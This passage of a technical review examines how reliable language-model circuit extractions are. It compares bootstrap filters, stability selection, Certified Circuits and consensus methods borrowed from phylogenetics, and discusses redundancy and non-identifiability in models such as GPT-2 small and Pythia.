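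With ten resamples, the interval is about a third of the correct width. If the threshold is zero, an edge can pass when its mean is 0.62 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to the same sign in about 73% of resamples. More than half of all edges with a true score of zero would pass, instead of the intended 5%. Increasing the number of resamples, $\tau$, narrows the interval further and makes the filter less strict. The correct interval is $\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\sigma_e$.

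The filter can still be useful for finding circuits. On validation data, it improved one competition score in all six combinations of model and task. That score rewards circuits for raising performance, so it favours edges that reliably help. The filter worsened a second score in four of the six combinations. This score rewards circuits for matching the full model, including the parts that work against the right answer. The best of three values for $\tau$ (5, 10 and 15) also differed between combinations, as expected for a tuning setting.

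### A limit on false edges

Even if the interval for each edge is correct, GPT-2 small has so many edges that some will pass almost any test by chance. Felsenstein noted the same problem with evolutionary trees. If two groups each have 95% confidence, the confidence that both are correct may be only 90%, and correcting for this across many related groups is hard.

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010 for choosing variables in statistical models, limits the expected number of mistakes across the whole selection. Applied to a circuit, it would repeatedly draw a random half of the prompts, extract $q$ edges from each half, and keep the edges that appear in at least a share $\pi$ of the extractions, where $\pi$ is above one half. If $N$ is the number of edges in the graph and $V$ the number of false edges kept, then

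$$E[V] \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{N}.$$

The proof uses the two halves of each random split of the prompts. If the method picks all false edges equally often and does no worse than random guessing, each false edge has a probability of at most $q/N$ of appearing in the circuit extracted from one half. Its probability of appearing in the circuits from both halves is at most $(q/N)^2$. An edge that appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the halves must appear in both halves of at least a fraction $2\pi - 1$ of the splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a false edge does so is at most $(q/N)^2/(2\pi - 1)$. Summing over at most $N$ false edges gives the bound.

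The term $q^2/N$ is also the number of edges that two random circuits of size $q$ share on average. For 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small it is 1.2, so with $\pi = 0.9$ the bound on the average number of false edges is 1.5. For 2,000-edge circuits, the bound is 154.

The assumption that all false edges are equally likely to be selected is doubtful for circuits, because extraction methods favour certain components. If the false edges in 200-edge circuits all came from a favoured group of 2,000, the same reasoning would give a limit of 25 false edges instead of 1.5. "False" also needs a definition, since almost every edge has some small effect. One option is to call an edge false if its true average score is below the cut-off, but then edges just below the cut-off are much more likely to be selected than other false edges.

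Parekh borrowed the idea for the stability scores in CIRCUS, which count how often an edge survives different pruning thresholds. The error bound does not apply to these scores because the thresholds are not random samples. Biologists have begun to use similar methods. *Consensus Tree Estimation with False Discovery Rate Control via Partially Ordered Sets* (Valdez Cabrera, Willis and Taeb, 2025) treats splits as features to select and limits the expected share of false ones. Its method has to allow for conflicts between splits, a complication that is largely absent in circuits.

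### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee, which concerns how far the prompts can change before an edge loses its place. Their method deletes each prompt with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, extracts a circuit from the prompts that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. Let $v_e$ be the probability that a circuit extracted in this way contains edge $e$. With a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half (unrelated to the $\tau$ in the competition filter), the method

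- certifies the edge as in the circuit if $v_e > \tau$;
- certifies it as outside the circuit if $1 - v_e > \tau$;
- abstains otherwise.

Only edges certified as "in" enter the final circuit. Because the method estimates $v_e$ from a finite number of runs, it certifies an edge only if a statistical test supports the decision. The test corrects for the large number of edges, so the chance of even one wrong decision is at most 0.1%.

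The certified radius is the number of prompts that someone may add, remove or replace:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the ratio is 5.67, so $r = 5$. The formula comes from the probability that the random deletions remove all $r$ replaced prompts, which is $p_{\text{del}}^r$. When that happens, the replacements can't affect the extraction, so the edge's share of the votes can fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. For five replacements this limit is 0.41, so a share of 0.95 stays above one half. For six it is 0.47, and the majority is no longer guaranteed.

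Anani and colleagues claim in their theorem that a certified edge remains certified after up to $r$ changes to the dataset, but they prove only that most votes stay on the same side. Suppose an extraction method always selects an edge unless one odd prompt is present. Before that prompt is added to the dataset, the edge gets 100% of the votes. Afterwards, deletion leaves the prompt in 10% of runs, so the edge's share falls to 90%. That is still a large majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the certification method abstains and the edge leaves the certified circuit after a single change.

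Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts for extraction and 100 for each test. The harder tests added distracting text to the prompts.

| Test | Ordinary circuit: accuracy | Ordinary circuit: share of edges | Certified circuit: accuracy | Certified circuit: share of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% | 30.0% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Harder IOI | 100% | 20.0% | 100% | 12.5% |
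| Greater-than | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| IOI, distracting text | 99% | 80.0% | 100% | 48.7% |
| Harder IOI, distracting text | 85% | 30.0% | 91% | 29.7% |
| Greater-than, distracting text | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 0.8% |

Most of the certified circuits are much smaller with about the same accuracy, which suggests that many edges with unstable votes were unnecessary. The comparison somewhat favours certification, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of $p_{\text{del}}$ and $\tau$ for each test and reported the best. The largest gain in accuracy, from 85% to 91%, is a difference of six prompts.

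For the harder IOI and greater-than tasks, the best setting deleted 99% of prompts in each run and gave a certified radius of 42 to 59, more than half the dataset in some cases. With 100 prompts, each run keeps one on average and about 37% of runs keep none, so the result depends partly on what the extraction returns for an empty set. The vote is mostly between single-prompt circuits, which makes it more like a concordance factor than a bootstrap. A large radius is also easier to reach when each run uses so little data.

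Results for image classifiers look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full ResNet-101 network recognized 7% of images, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile images. The higher scores therefore don't show that a circuit is faithful. A circuit that matched the full network's behavior would have scored about 7%.

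Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds and report an average Jaccard index of 0.973 between the resulting image-classifier circuits. The seeds change only which images the procedure deletes, while the network and the full image set stay the same. The high agreement shows that 1,000 runs leave little Monte Carlo error, but it does not test whether separately trained networks have the same circuit.

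Certification takes little time when the method can store scores for individual inputs. For one image class, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds with stored scores, compared with about 17 minutes without them. A single ordinary extraction took 1.0 second.

### When high support is wrong

All these methods measure how an extraction changes when the data change. If the extraction makes the same mistake on every sample, the wrong answer will have high support. Felsenstein warned in 1985 that the bootstrap shows which tree a method would produce from repeated samples, and that this may not be the true tree if the method is inconsistent.

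A well-known case is long-branch attraction. Suppose the true tree pairs species A with B and C with D, but A and C have evolved much faster than B and D. A and C will sometimes change to the same DNA letter independently, and parsimony can count these coincidences as evidence of common ancestry. Let each column have two possible states, with a 40% chance of a change on the branches to A and C and 5% on the other three branches. Then 13.9% of columns favour pairing A with C, and only 3.8% favour the true pairing. With 100 columns, parsimony returns the wrong tree about 99% of the time. With 1,000 columns, it almost always does, and the bootstrap gives the false split nearly 100% support.

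In a circuit, the form of ablation can have the same effect. Suppose an edge carries a constant signal that later components depend on to work normally. Setting the signal to zero damages the output on every prompt, so the edge has 100% support under zero ablation. But the signal is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so it can't determine which name the model chooses. Replacing it with its corrupted value changes nothing, so the edge's score is zero.

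A badly designed corrupted prompt can have a similar effect. If the replacement names in an IOI dataset are all rarer than the originals, the clean and corrupted prompts differ in name frequency as well as in which name occurs twice. Edges that respond to rare names may then be included in the circuit every time. EAP can also consistently miss an important edge if the edge's gradient is near zero on every prompt, because its score will then be near zero too.

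More prompts make such errors look more certain. Suppose an edge has no real effect, but a flaw in the corrupted prompts adds 0.10 to its average score, and the cut-off is 0.05. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the chance that the edge enters the circuit is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{(0.10 - 0.05)\sqrt{n}}{1}\right),$$

which is 69% with 100 prompts, 94% with 1,000 and practically 100% with 10,000. No circuit study seems to have measured how often this happens, so the comparison with long-branch attraction rests on how the methods work rather than on experiments.

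To look for errors of this kind, a researcher has to change the procedure as well as the prompts, for example by recalculating support with another form of ablation and a differently constructed set of corrupted prompts. If an edge has high support in one version and almost none in the other, either version may be flawed. A faithfulness test can fail to reveal the problem if it uses the same ablation and corrupted prompts as the extraction, because removing the falsely selected edge will appear to damage the circuit.

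## Building a consensus circuit from many extractions

Support values rate edges one at a time, but a researcher describing a mechanism usually needs a single circuit. Biologists with a hundred bootstrap trees combine them into a consensus tree, usually by keeping every split that appears in more than half of the trees. Those splits always form a tree, but edges chosen by the same rule from a set of circuits may not connect the input to the output.

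### Rules for combining trees

Bryant illustrates the main rules with three rooted trees of six species, a to f. Leaving out single species and the full set, the trees have these clades:

- tree 1: abc, def, de
- tree 2: abc, abcf, de
- tree 3: abc, ab, def, ef

Each rule selects different clades for the consensus. The last column adds up the Robinson-Foulds distances from the consensus to the three trees.

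| Rule | What it keeps | Clades in the example | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Clades in every tree | abc | 7 |
| Majority | Clades in more than half of the trees | abc, def, de | 5 |
| Loose | Clades that conflict with none of the trees | abc, ab | 8 |
| Greedy | Majority clades, then others in order of frequency if they fit | abc, def, de, ab | 6 |

The majority tree always has the smallest total distance to the input trees, which makes it a median tree. Suppose a clade appears in $m$ of $k$ trees. Including it in the consensus adds $k - m$ to the total distance, and leaving it out adds $m$, so including it lowers the total exactly when $m$ is more than half of $k$. The majority tree includes exactly the clades that meet this condition.

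The greedy rule gives a more detailed tree, but some of that detail is arbitrary when two conflicting clades are equally common. For example, if one tree pairs a with b and another pairs a with c, the result from Phylip, a widely used software package, depends on which tree comes first in the input file. The asymmetric median tree avoids this by searching for the set of compatible splits with the highest total frequency, but the search becomes very hard with many species.

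Bryant attributes much of the long dispute over consensus trees to how biologists interpret them. A consensus tree summarizes a collection of trees. Some biologists have treated it as a new inference about evolution, although most rules for building one were designed for their mathematical properties.

### Why majority splits always form a tree

Suppose there are 100 trees, and two splits each appear in at least 51 of them. If no tree contained both splits, there would be at least 102 trees. At least one tree must therefore contain both, so the two splits are compatible. The same argument applies to every pair of majority splits. It doesn't work at exactly 50%, because two conflicting splits could each appear in a different half of the trees.

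The second step is that pairwise compatible splits can all fit into one tree, which Bryant cites as a known result. Together, the two steps guarantee that the majority splits form a tree, although that tree may leave some branching unresolved.

Any two majority edges must also appear together in at least one circuit, but this doesn't guarantee that the majority edges form a working circuit, because deleting the other edges can easily remove a connection the circuit needs. Trees don't have this problem, because a set of splits fails to be a tree only if it contains a conflict, and deleting splits can't create one.

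Suppose three extractions return these circuits:

- circuit 1: in→a, a→out
- circuit 2: in→a, a→b, b→out
- circuit 3: in→c, c→out

Each circuit connects the input to the output. The edge in→a appears in two of them and every other edge appears in only one, so the majority circuit contains only in→a. This circuit does not connect the input to the output, so its faithfulness is zero.

*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) gives a similar example with three graphs in which every node has an outgoing edge, but the majority graph has a node without one. The paper studies which properties survive when a rule combines several graphs into one, and generalizes Arrow's theorem on the limits of voting. For many properties, the only rules that decide each edge separately and always preserve the property are those where one fixed graph or a fixed group of graphs determines the result.

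Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem for circuits. Raising it can only remove more edges. Lowering it until it keeps every edge gives the union of all the circuits, which always reaches the output but also contains every edge that entered a circuit by chance. If ten extractions return ten routes that share no edges, any threshold above 10% removes every edge.

### Repairing a broken consensus

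One fix is to count complete paths instead of edges, so that whatever is kept is connected. But in the example, each of the three paths occurs only once, so none has a majority. Long paths are also less likely than single edges to appear in another extraction.

Another is to look for the edge set with the smallest total distance to the extracted circuits, but to consider only sets in which every edge lies on a path from input to output:

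| Candidate | Edges that differ from circuits 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Reaches the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority edges | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | No |
| Circuit 1 | 0, 3, 4 | 7 | Yes |
| Circuit 2 | 3, 0, 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Circuit 3 | 4, 5, 0 | 9 | Yes |
| Union of all three | 4, 3, 4 | 11 | Yes |

Circuit 1 is the best connected candidate here. Searching graphs as large as a language model's could take far too long, and Endriss and Grandi note that distance-based rules are typically intractable. An approximate method could start from the majority edges and add the best-supported edges that complete a path.

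*Graph-Based Method for Constructing Consensus Trees* (Torquet, Jansson and Tahiri, 2025) describes a similar method for trees. It merges all the input trees into one graph, weights each connection by how many trees contain it, and builds a spanning tree that favours high weights. It also counts how often each clade occurs, because a species can attach by a different connection in every tree and still belong to the same clade in most of them. Similarly, node a in the circuit example appears in two of the three circuits, but each of its outgoing edges appears in only one. Node support would show that the node belongs in the consensus, even though its connection to the output remains uncertain.

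The simplest fix is to report the most central extracted circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. Endriss and Grandi describe a similar rule that returns the input graph nearest to the majority result. Both rules choose circuit 1 in the example. Because the chosen circuit always comes from an actual extraction, it is as well connected as the extraction method makes it. But it also keeps the noise of that extraction. If 200-edge circuits share a stable core of 144 edges, the most central one still includes 56 edges that other extractions would replace.

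*Query Circuits* (2025) extracts circuits from several paraphrases of a prompt and keeps the one that best recovers the model's performance on the original, rather than the most central one. EAP-IG sometimes failed to find a faithful circuit from the prompt itself but found small, faithful ones from its paraphrases. Selecting by performance is useful for explaining one answer but risky for summarizing many extractions, because the best of many candidates may score well partly by luck and may resemble none of the others.

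Researchers can also combine the edge scores before selecting any edges. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) merged the scores of three variants of EAP, and also used such scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Doing both worked best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that this combination scored highest at finding circuits that raise performance, in the same competition where Nikankin and colleagues tested their bootstrap filter. Nikankin and colleagues did especially well at matching the full model, so the best method depended on the metric. Combining scores avoids a yes-or-no vote on each edge, but the final cut-off can still leave gaps in the circuit.

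### Testing the consensus circuit itself

A consensus circuit is new and untested unless the researcher chooses one of the extracted circuits. Combining faithful circuits doesn't guarantee a faithful consensus, as the majority circuit in→a shows. The researcher should measure the consensus circuit's faithfulness on new prompts, with the same form of ablation used for the individual circuits, and compare it with the faithfulness of individual circuits of the same size.

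High agreement between circuits does not replace this test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds consensus circuits from the components shared by a task's single-prompt circuits. In the paper's revised version, components that appeared in at least half of the EAP-IG circuits made up 89% of a prompt's circuit in the median case, and components that appeared in all of them made up 39% on average. In circuits of individual neurons, those that appeared in at least half of the circuits made up only 4%, and those that appeared in at least 85% made up almost none.

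To find out whether the consensus matters, the study sets it to zero and compares the damage with that from a random control set of the same size and mix of component types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without control set} - \text{accuracy without consensus}}{\text{accuracy of full model}}.$$

On Boolean logic, the component consensus covered most of each prompt's circuit, but removing it did little more damage than removing the control set. Neuron circuits showed the opposite pattern on most tasks. The few neurons that recurred in at least half of the prompts had a necessity of about 51 percentage points. Raising the threshold to 85% left the neuron consensus nearly empty and reduced its necessity to between 5 and 19 points, so a threshold that suits components can be too strict for finer units.

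This test measures whether the consensus circuit is necessary for the model's behavior. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient without the rest of the model, so a consensus circuit can pass one test and fail the other.

### CIRCUS: a consensus over pruning settings

Parekh's CIRCUS is the most direct application of consensus to circuits so far. It prunes one attribution graph under several settings, each with a threshold for nodes and a threshold for edges, and sorts the edges into three tiers:

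- core edges survive under every setting;
- contingent edges survive under at least half of the settings, but not all;
- noise edges survive under fewer than half.

The core is a strict consensus, containing only the edges that survive every setting. Parekh points out that it is trivial if the settings are nested, so that stricter settings keep a subset of the edges kept by looser ones. The consensus is then the same as the strictest circuit. With three nested settings, this happened on all 50 prompts tested on Gemma-2-2B and all 20 tested on Llama-3.2-1B.

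To avoid nesting, Parekh combined a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold in some settings and did the reverse in others. The first kind of setting keeps few nodes but many of the edges between them, while the second keeps many nodes but few edges. With nine such settings, two circuits for the same prompt had an average Jaccard index of about a third. The consensus matched one of the nine circuits on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts. It may still be close to what a single setting with two strict thresholds would produce, because an edge that survives both kinds of setting has to connect important nodes and be important itself.

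Parekh reports that consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits. This ratio comes from the three nested settings, where the consensus has 625 edges and the union has roughly 25,000. Because the settings are nested, the consensus is the strictest circuit and the union is the loosest, so the ratio measures only how far apart the thresholds were.

The patching experiment is better evidence that the core matters. For each of 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer.

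| Nodes patched | Mean shift towards the other answer |
|---|---|
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 |
| Same number of random nodes | 6.8 |
| Same number of nodes, matched on influence | 1.6 |
| All nodes in the union | 34.2 |

The consensus nodes produced 57% of the shift that the whole union produced, far more than either control. The influence-matched nodes did worse than the random ones, which is odd because matching on influence should make a control stronger. The experiment patches nodes, so it supports the choice of features but not the edges between them. It also doesn't show that the consensus would reproduce the answer with everything else ablated.

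Parekh's other main measure is the share of the graph's total edge weight that a circuit retains. With nine settings, the consensus retained 81% on Gemma and 89% on Llama. But it beat randomly drawn sets of the same number of edges on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts. The best single setting for each prompt, chosen afterwards, beat the consensus on 44 of the 50.

CIRCUS varies the thresholds applied to one graph, but not the prompt, the transcoder or the model. A core edge has therefore survived only changes in threshold, and it could disappear when the prompt is paraphrased. Pruning adds only about 5% to the computing time, so a researcher could repeat the procedure for many prompts. Each edge's stability across thresholds and its support across prompts should be recorded separately, because a combined average would not show which of the two was low.

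### When extractions fall into groups

A single consensus works poorly when the inputs disagree systematically. Makarenkov, Barseghyan and Tahiri (2023), in *Inferring multiple consensus trees and supertrees using clustering*, show four trees of seven species that form two similar pairs. The majority tree for all four has no internal branches, while the consensus tree for each pair has several.

Different routes through a network can have the same effect. Suppose ACDC returns in→a→out in half of the extractions and in→c→out in the other half. Every edge then has 50% support, so majority rule deletes both routes, even though every extraction found one of them.

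Biologists can display such conflicts in a consensus network, which includes every split above a lower threshold, such as 20%, and draws conflicting splits as boxes. Multipolar consensus, one of the methods that Makarenkov and colleagues review, instead looks for the smallest number of trees that together contain all the splits above the threshold, placing conflicting splits in different trees.

The circuit counterpart of a consensus network is the union of the circuits, with each edge labelled by its support. It is simple to draw because edges don't conflict, but the labels don't show which edges belong together. In the example, the four edges with 50% support could form two alternative routes or could each appear independently. Counting how often pairs of edges occur together distinguishes these cases. Two independent edges would occur together in about 25% of extractions. Here, in→a and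 a→out occur together in 50%, and in→a and in→c never do, as expected for alternative routes.

With more edges, it is easier to cluster the extractions first and build one consensus per cluster. K-medoids, a common method for trees, chooses $k$ of the input trees as centres, assigns every other tree to the nearest centre, and adjusts the centres to minimize the total distance. It requires only a table of distances, so it would work equally well with Jaccard distances between circuits. In the redundant-route example, it would return two clusters, and the researcher could report "through a or through c".

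To choose $k$, Torquet and colleagues use the silhouette score. If a tree's average distance is $u$ to the rest of its own cluster and $v$ to the nearest other cluster, its score is

$$\frac{v - u}{\max(u, v)}.$$

A circuit at an average distance of 0.3 from its own cluster and 0.8 from the nearest other cluster would score 0.63. The silhouette score needs at least two clusters, so it can't show whether the circuits should be divided at all. Makarenkov and colleagues report the same limitation for several tree-clustering methods, which always return more than one consensus tree. Clustering new extractions from a single prompt template would show how high the score gets when the differences are mostly noise.

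Circuits appear to form clusters in practice. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced IOI circuits one prompt at a time and found well-defined clusters. These depended mainly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, whereas they depended on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M, so clusters found in one model can't be assumed to exist in another.

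Franco and colleagues also label each edge with the signal it carries, which is a direction in the model's internal representation that makes a head attend where it does. Across IOI prompts in four languages, the circuits reused many components, but the signals were often specific to one language, so a consensus based on components alone would have merged circuits that can be distinguished by their signals.

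Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a faithfulness test can miss such a merger. They extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mixture of addition and entity binding, a task in which the model has to recall which object is in which box.

| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
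|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. It was largely the two circuits combined, which its high scores did not show.

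Rai and colleagues therefore group the prompts before extracting any circuits. They represent each prompt by its list of edge scores, cluster the lists without using labels for prompt type, and extract one circuit per cluster. The resulting circuits were faithful to different sets of prompts. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms. Grouping by scores also avoids the noise that the cut-off adds to finished circuits.

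### Limiting false splits and edges

Majority rule doesn't take the number of trees into account. A split in 6 of 10 trees passes, and so does one in 600 of 1,000, although the first could easily be an accident of sampling. The method that Valdez Cabrera and colleagues developed in 2025 requires a majority plus a margin. It uses half of the trees to narrow down the candidates. It then builds a tree from the other half step by step, adding a species or a split only if the share of trees that support the addition is at least

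$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{M}{q}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trees in the second half, $q$ is the permitted average share of false features, and $M$ depends on how many alternatives the search could have chosen and how far the tree has grown. With $n = 40$, $q = 0.15$ and $M = 1$, the required support is 72%. As more trees are added, it falls towards one half.

The guarantee assumes that the trees are independent draws from the same source, and that no false addition has the support of more than half of the trees that source would produce. A systematic error such as long-branch attraction can violate the second assumption.

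The method is also conservative. In simulations with ten species, it made a false discovery in only one case, with just 20 trees and $q = 0.3$. On 85 gene trees for 15 organisms, it returned nothing at $q = 0.10$. At $q = 0.15$, it returned ten organisms and one split, between eukaryotes (which include animals) and archaea (single-celled organisms). The computation becomes impractical at about 20 species, mainly because comparing trees takes too long.

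Much of that work is unnecessary for circuits, because edges can be tested separately. Suppose a researcher extracts circuits from 100 independent sets of prompts in GPT-2 small, and calls an edge false if at most half of all such extractions would include it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a false edge appears in at least a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + t$ of $n$ extractions with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. To keep the chance of even one false edge among 32,491 below 5%, the margin has to be

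$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\log(32{,}491 / 0.05)}{2 \times 100}} \approx 0.26.$$

An edge would therefore need to appear in at least 76 of the 100 circuits. Bootstrap resamples of one prompt set wouldn't be suitable, because they aren't independent draws from the task. Certified Circuits also requires more than a bare majority, but it guards against changes to one dataset. Neither approach ensures that the surviving edges connect the input to the output.

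### Weighting by performance on new data

Consensus rules usually give every input an equal vote, even if some inputs are much worse than others. *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead weights the votes when combining causal graphs, which show which variables influence which others. Different methods often produce different causal graphs from the same data. The researchers fit each candidate graph to half of the data, measure how well it predicts the other half, and give more weight to graphs that predict better. They repeat this over many random splits and average the weights.

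Causal graphs can't contain cycles, but majority rule can create them. Suppose one graph contains a→b and b→c, another b→c and c→a, and a third c→a and a→b. Each edge appears in two of the three graphs, so majority rule keeps all three edges, which form a cycle. Wu, Wang and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every edge kept has weighted support above $1 - 1/p$, where $p$ is the number of variables. Each graph must lack at least one edge of any cycle, so the average support of the edges in a cycle of length $L$ is at most $1 - 1/L$. This is no more than $1 - 1/p$, because a cycle can't have more than $p$ edges. With 100 variables, the threshold is 99%. It is more practical to use a lower threshold and then remove the weakest edges until no cycles remain.

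In simulations with 100 variables and nine candidate methods, the combined graph was usually about as accurate as the best candidate. In two of the three network types, one candidate received at least 97% of the weight, so the procedure mostly selected the best method instead of blending several. This still helped, because the best method differed between network types. When the true network was a chain, the combined graph averaged about 1 wrong edge, compared with about 10 for a method that gave bootstrap graphs equal votes.

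A researcher could weight each extracted circuit by its faithfulness on prompts that weren't used to extract it, so that circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour hardly affect the consensus. No published circuit study appears to have tried this. The circuits would need to have the same number of edges, because larger circuits tend to be more faithful and would otherwise dominate the consensus. The finished consensus circuit would have to be tested on prompts that weren't used for weighting.

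## Whether circuits with different edges do the same work

Overlap scores, support values and consensus circuits describe which edges an extraction returns. But two circuits can do the same computation even if they share few edges, and different computations even if they share nearly all of them. To find out whether their computations match, a researcher has to run the circuits and intervene on them.

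### Redundant routes and backup heads

When two routes through a network carry the same information, ACDC can return one route on one run and the other on the next. The two circuits may then share no edges but both pass a faithfulness test.

The direction of patching also affects which edges are found. Makou and colleagues explain that when two routes run in parallel, corrupting one signal in a clean run finds neither route, while restoring one clean signal in a corrupted run finds both. When the answer depends on every link in a chain, corrupting finds all the links, while restoring finds only the last.

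Backup heads can take over when other heads are disabled, which earlier work cited by Makou and colleagues calls the Hydra effect. As a result, a faithful circuit may differ from the one the model normally uses. In indirect object identification (IOI), a circuit that includes the backup name movers but not the regular ones could reproduce the answer, even though the regular heads do most of the copying in the intact model.

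### Many perfect circuits in one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the circuits that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and called it perfect if it made no errors on the validation data. They found 85 perfect circuits in this network, which had only 18 connections.

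They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activity. The perfect circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, this network's explanation is non-identifiable, because thousands of incompatible explanations pass the tests.

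The count of 85 is somewhat generous, because adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit can leave it perfect, so some of the 85 may contain others. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still did not narrow the candidates to one.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* similarly reports that wider layers gave more equivalent circuits and simpler tasks gave more redundant ones. Training methods that make networks sparse were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

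Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. The first half was too large to search, but if it contains even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits this way. Still, these results make it risky to conclude that two circuits use different mechanisms because their edge lists differ, since one network can have thousands of circuits with different edges that all perform the same task.

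### Four functional tests

Researchers have used four kinds of test to compare what circuits do.

| Test | Procedure | What a match supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by prompt | Run both circuits on the same prompts and compare which ones they get right | The circuits succeed and fail on the same inputs | Different computations that give the same answers |
| Transfer | Run a circuit on prompts from another condition | The circuit is sufficient there too | Whether the intact model uses it there |
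| Activation swap | Copy an internal signal from a run under one condition into a run under another | Both conditions store the information in a compatible form at that point | How the model computed the information |
| Ablation of differing edges | Add or remove only the edges that one circuit has and the other lacks | Those edges do not matter specially for one condition | Edges that can stand in for one another |

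A circuit that transfers perfectly to new prompts may work through a backup route that the model rarely uses on them. Swapping activations in the intact model avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on which layer is swapped.

### Rare words, common words and 75 circuits

Makou and colleagues used all four tests to check whether language models copy rare and common words with different circuits. In their task, the model is given five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and it should predict the target next. The rule is the same for rare and common words.

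They drew words from four frequency bands, with centres ranging from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times per condition on newly generated prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

The table gives the main results. The "core" consists of the edges that appear in all five conditions.

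| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Core accuracy, selected edges only | Core accuracy, whole components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% | 30% | 51% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% | 62% | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 51% | 99% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% | 42% | 99% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% | 12% | 97% |

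In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects. But most of the disagreement was also present between repeated extractions from one band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits. Yet a circuit extracted from one set of prompts was about as accurate on another set from the same band as on its own. The ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.99 and 1.02 in all five models.

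To measure transfer between bands, Makou and colleagues started with the core and added the edges specific to one band. They compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the other conditions:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{mean gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}.$$

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, for an efficiency of 97%. Edges that served only one condition would have an efficiency near zero. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization because the circuits look specialized but their differences have no matching effect on function.

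The 81% to 97% range may partly reflect edges that several conditions share. Makou and colleagues define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition. But in all five models, the reported gain equals the gap between the core and the full circuit to three decimal places. The added edges therefore seem to include everything outside the core, even edges shared by two, three or four conditions, which would be expected to help several bands.

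A separate result is more convincing. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. The edges found in only one or two conditions, which make the circuits look different, added almost nothing.

The averages also hide an asymmetry in how well circuits transfer between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two more common bands were 72% accurate on the two rarer bands, where the rarer bands' own circuits averaged 83%. Circuits from the rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, compared with 91% for the common bands' own circuits. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. In this model, they had about a fifth more edges. This explanation is plausible, and repeating the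 comparison with circuits of equal size would test it.

### Which interventions support the result

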